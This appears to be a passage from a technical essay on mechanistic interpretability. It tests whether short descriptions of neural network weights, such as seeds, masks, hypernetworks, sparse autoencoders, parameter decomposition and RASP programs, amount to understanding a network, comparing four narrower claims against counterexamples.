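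A list of readable features is weak evidence of learned structure unless the same method finds far fewer of them in a network with randomised weights. For example, if someone trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer generated from an arbitrary seed and found a feature for "small", the feature would most likely come from the word's regular appearance in the input text.

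## Narrower claims about shortness that survive the counterexamples

Seeds, masks and hypernetworks refute the claim that any short description of a network's weights brings understanding. Someone could still defend a narrower claim, by adding a condition on the description's parts, its language or its running time. Four such claims are:

1. Separable parts: a person understands a network if they have a short description of it whose parts they can understand one at a time, and the explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole.
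2. Few parts per input: a person understands how a network responds to an input if they understand a few components of its weights that produce the response, and removing any combination of the other components leaves the response unchanged.
3. Readable language: a person understands a network if they have a short program for it in a language whose every instruction they can follow.
4. Time limit: a person understands a network if they have a short description from which a program can generate its weights quickly.

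A case refutes one of these claims if it meets the condition and still leaves the computation unexplained.

### Features that people can understand separately

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending a network's activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, which contains the list of features. For each token, the sender then transmits which features are active and how strongly. With L active features out of D, and B bits for each strength, a token takes at most about

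L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

One autoencoder for GPT-2 typically uses 65 of its 25,000 features per token. Identifying those features and giving each strength in 7 bits takes about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the layer's 768 activations at the same precision. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because it reproduces the activations only approximately. Its decoder contains 19.2 million numbers, so at 32 bits each, the bits saved exceed the decoder's size after about 155,000 tokens.

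Activating fewer features does not always shorten the description. In the extreme case, the list could contain a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active for each text. The paper reports 13,993 bits per token for this case, but its own formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405.

A short code can also be unreadable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a zip file, which does not obviously bring more understanding than the original. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of an activation pattern z, then

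e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" separately also understands "big blue ball". If features didn't combine this way, a reader might also have to learn how they interact, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, features do combine this way to describe the activations, because the decoder adds one fixed list of numbers for each active feature. With a nonlinear decoder, they generally would not.

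Given this requirement, description length can help choose between sets of features. Suppose two independent features each occur in 10% of tokens. Recording them separately takes 0.938 bits per token. Adding a third feature for tokens that have both reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, but increases the length to 0.954 bits. If the two features always occurred together, one combined feature would be better, at 0.469 bits.

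Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on MNIST digits. They trained autoencoders with feature lists of different lengths to reproduce the pictures with the same error, then calculated how many bits each description took. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. Autoencoders with more active features used small fragments of digits, while those with very few used shapes close to whole digits from the training set.

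This suggests that the shortest additive description can divide pictures into parts that people recognise. But the researchers judged the parts by eye, and all the autoencoders they compared were additive, so the experiment does not show how much the additivity requirement contributed. They also trained the autoencoders on the pictures rather than on a classifier's activations, so the strokes do not explain how any network tells a 3 from an 8.

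Even a description of activations may explain little of the computation. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often reconstructed the activations of random transformers about as well as those of trained ones. A seeded random transformer can therefore have a short, additive description of its activations, but most of the features only indicate the current token. The claim about separable parts is plausible only if the explanations of the parts must add up to an explanation of the network's behaviour.

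A selected seed does not meet that condition, because changing one bit changes nearly every weight. A mask usually doesn't either, because the effect of one bit depends on the others. Suppose one connection contributes 2 to a unit, another contributes −3, and the unit turns negative sums into zero. Adding the first connection raises the output from 0 to 2 if the second is absent, but leaves it at 0 if the second is present.

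The toy hypernetwork with two embedding numbers meets the condition. When both numbers are 0, the generated network adds its inputs. Setting either number to 1 subtracts the smaller input from the result, and setting both to 1 subtracts it twice. For 7 and 4, this gives 11 − 4 − 4 = 3, the distance between them. Someone who knows what each number does separately can predict their combined effect, but can learn what each does only by analysing the generated networks. The effects add up because each number controls a different middle unit. Nobody has shown that the embeddings of large hypernetworks work this way.

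### Weights that divide into components

Activations are the results of a computation, while weights help to carry it out. Parameter decomposition therefore splits up the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to have three properties:

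- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves few layers and, within a layer, few independent patterns of weights.

Braun and colleagues derive these properties from the minimum description length principle. They want the shortest description of the components the network uses on each input. For each batch of inputs, their method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then trains the highest-ranking components to reproduce the output without the others.

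They tested it on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network compressed 40 features into 10 units and reconstructed them. The method's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 would be perfect), but were about 6% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 middle units. The method found a component for each function, although some components also partly computed a second one.

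The method was hard to scale because each component took as much memory as the whole network. It also required a good guess at how many components each input needs, and it relied on gradients to estimate what each component contributes, which can be a poor guide. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent detects one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. For each input, a small trained function predicts the subcomponent's causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same, while also pushing g towards 0. A subcomponent with g = 0 must therefore be safe to remove, weaken or keep. The researchers tested this version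 only on toy networks.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that requiring few components per input is not enough by itself. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, with weights chosen to give the right output for that input alone, and then add a final component that makes the sum match the original weights. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would be a lookup table and would not explain how the network works. Requiring that the unneeded components be removable in any combination rules this out, because leaving some of them in place would generally change the output.

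The 2026 version tests this requirement more strictly, by also searching for the combination of removals that does the most damage. Its training objective is a weighted sum of five penalties:

1. the change in output under the most damaging removals the search finds;
2. the change in output under random removals;
3. the total causal importance of the subcomponents;
4. an extra cost for subcomponents that are important on many inputs;
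5. the difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

The network that computes the distance between x and y shows why the extra penalty matters. The weights on x and y are 1 and −1 into one middle unit, and −1 and 1 into the other. Together they form a rank-one matrix, so one subcomponent could contain them all and be important on every input. Splitting the matrix by unit gives one subcomponent that matters when x is larger and another that matters when y is larger. Only one of them is important on each input, so the total importance is the same. But over 1,000 inputs, half with x larger and half with y larger, the extra penalty falls from about 10 to 9 per input, so the split that matches the explanation a person would give has the lower penalty.

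Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 matrices, containing about 28 million of the weights, into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of those in use (2.1%) were important at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles. For example, one pair in an attention layer detects "it" together with certain forms of verbs such as "to be".

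The original model's prediction loss was 2.71, and keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the decomposition misses much of what the model learned later.

It also fails under stronger tests. A search for damaging removals made the model's predictions diverge from the original by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40 after 320 steps, where 0 means identical. In one example, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict a closing bracket when the others were removed, but the prediction failed when the search chose which of the others to leave in. For a similar prediction, the explanation obtained with the stricter test had 162 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how strict the test should be, since a strong enough search can exploit harmless noise.

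The researchers tested their understanding by editing one subcomponent by hand to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose a favourable case.

This decomposition is not a short description of the weights, because the subcomponents in use contain 15 to 38 million numbers, about as many as the matrices they replace. Only the part needed at each position is small, at most about 800,000 numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues add that a short description of the weights a network uses is only a proxy for a short description of its computation, because it leaves out how the weights interact through the network's nonlinear steps.

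### What the method should find in a masked random network

Nobody appears to have tried parameter decomposition on a masked random network, so the following is a prediction. Some toy networks in the earlier experiments contained fixed random matrices, but Braun and colleagues did not decompose those matrices.

A supermask fails the removal test, although it may look like a decomposition into weights that matter and weights that don't. In the earlier example with four random middle units, the mask keeps two units, and the masked network outputs 3 for the inputs 7 and 4. Putting the other two units back changes the output to −8. The method would therefore have to work on the masked network, with the dropped weights set to zero.

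If the mask copies a known target network, the method should find roughly the target's components, spread over more units and with some noise from the imperfect sums. A copy of the distance network should split into a component for each case, as the original does, while a copy of a tangled classifier should be at least as hard to split as the original. For masks trained directly on a task, the result would depend on whether training gave different connections different functions.

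An unmasked random network with ReLU activations is a useful comparison. About half its units output zero on a typical input, so a simple decomposition by unit would need about half its components for each input. If the method needed only 2% of its components, the structure might come from the inputs. In a language model, for example, some weights matter only when a particular token appears.

A hypernetwork can also produce weights as a sum of matrices, but the matrices need not be components in the required sense. For example, the toy generator builds the distance network from three matrices, and all three are necessary for every pair of positive inputs.

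### Programs in a language people can follow

The simplest way to rule out seeds is to restrict the decoder to programs that people can read. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles such programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers compute. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are x's, in two steps:

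1. Write 1 for each token that is an x and 0 for each other token.
2. At each position, average these numbers over all the tokens so far.

For the tokens x, a, c, x, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the activations and builds an attention head to do the averaging, so someone who has the program can predict the output, name the intermediate results and find them in the network. The program comes close to meeting the standard for explanations in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is that they could run as code and that their steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

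The restriction rules out the seed as a description because RASP has no instruction for filling a network with pseudo-random weights. The compiler would almost certainly never produce the network that plays Frostbite from any short program. However, a designer could add an instruction that means "build the network from seed n", like the one-letter command that prints GPT-2's weights. Excluding such instructions requires judging which ones a person can follow, and that judgement is about the choice of language rather than the program.

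A mask does not meet the condition as it stands, because a list of kept and dropped weights contains no steps. The restriction also has to cover the decoder. Text-to-LoRA's task descriptions are in plain English, but nobody can follow the neural network that turns them into weights.

Most networks are trained, not compiled from a program, so someone would also have to find the program. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* conjectures that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. It calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argues that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. The conjecture does not imply that the programs for these algorithms are short.

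Even a short program with clear instructions may have unpredictable results. In the cellular automaton Rule 30, each cell in a row is 0 or 1. A cell's next value is the value to its left, flipped if the cell itself or the one to its right is 1. From a single starting 1, the centre cell produces a chaotic sequence that begins 1, 1, 0, 1. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) reports a 74.5-bit program for the first 500 values. A reader can explain any value by working through the steps, but there is no known shortcut for predicting a distant one. The claim survives only if understanding a computation means being able to follow it, which is weaker than being able to predict its result.

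Silva's system searches automatically for programs of this kind. It accepts a program only if the program is shorter than the data and correctly predicts values the search did not use. It succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, but many of these were duplicates. Counting each distinct sequence once, it succeeded on 606 of 2,095. The sequences come from integer formulas and cellular automata, which are much simpler than the behaviour of a large trained network.

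### Time-bounded complexity

One might hope to rule out unhelpful short programs by limiting how long they may run. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. A related measure, which Leonid Levin introduced, has no fixed limit but charges for time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of its running time).

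Neither measure rules out a seed. The 2 KB script and 64-bit seed that generate a million weights take 16,064 bits, and even if they run for a billion steps, Levin's measure adds only 30 bits for the running time. Liu and Pass (2020) note in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the output of a pseudo-random generator always has low Kᵗ when the time limit is comfortably longer than the generator's running time. Masks and hypernetworks can also produce their weights within such a limit.

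A strict limit on running time excludes some descriptions, such as a program that has to repeat a long training run. Levin's measure instead adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length. This makes little difference even for such a program, since 10²¹ steps add only about 70 bits and 10⁴⁰ steps add about 133.

Even when a string has a short, fast program, it can be hard to tell. One-way functions, which most cryptography depends on, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Liu and Pass proved that such functions exist if and only if every efficient program fails to compute Kᵗ, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within time t, on a non-negligible share of strings. Silva proves that if one-way functions exist, then for every fast search method there is a family of strings that all have short, fast programs, but the method fails to find such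 a program for almost all of them.

Limiting the observer's computing time is more promising. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider the shortest two-part description of some data that an observer can use within a time limit. They call the size of the model in this description epiplexity, and treat the rest as random to the observer. One rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss.

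On this measure, seeded weights contain almost no structure for someone without the seed, because a secure generator's output looks random to any observer with limited computing time. The measure therefore avoids treating the seed as an explanation. But by this measure, the Frostbite network's weights also contain almost no structure, even though the network does something that needs explaining.

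The measure is more informative about behaviour. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training program are short, so by Kolmogorov complexity the trained network contains little information. An observer who cannot repeat the training can still learn a great deal from the network.

### The claims compared

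| Added condition | Selected seed | Learned mask | Hypernetwork | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable parts | Not met | Usually not met | Met by the toy generator, which people can explain; not shown for large ones | Yes |
| Few parts per input | Not met by the seed itself; untested on the weights | Untested; a copy should split about as well as its target | Not met by the toy generator's matrices; untested on large generated networks | So far |
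| Readable language | Not met, unless the language includes the generator | Not met by the mask itself | Not met if the decoder is an unexplained network | Yes, for following the steps |
| Time limit | Met, but the computation is unexplained | Met, but the computation may be unexplained | Met, but the computation may be unexplained | No |

Researchers could fill one of the gaps by decomposing a digit classifier and the masked copy that Pensia and colleagues made of it. The claim about few parts per input would be weakened if the copy split into a few simple components that passed the removal tests, but people who had studied those components still could not predict the copy's answers.
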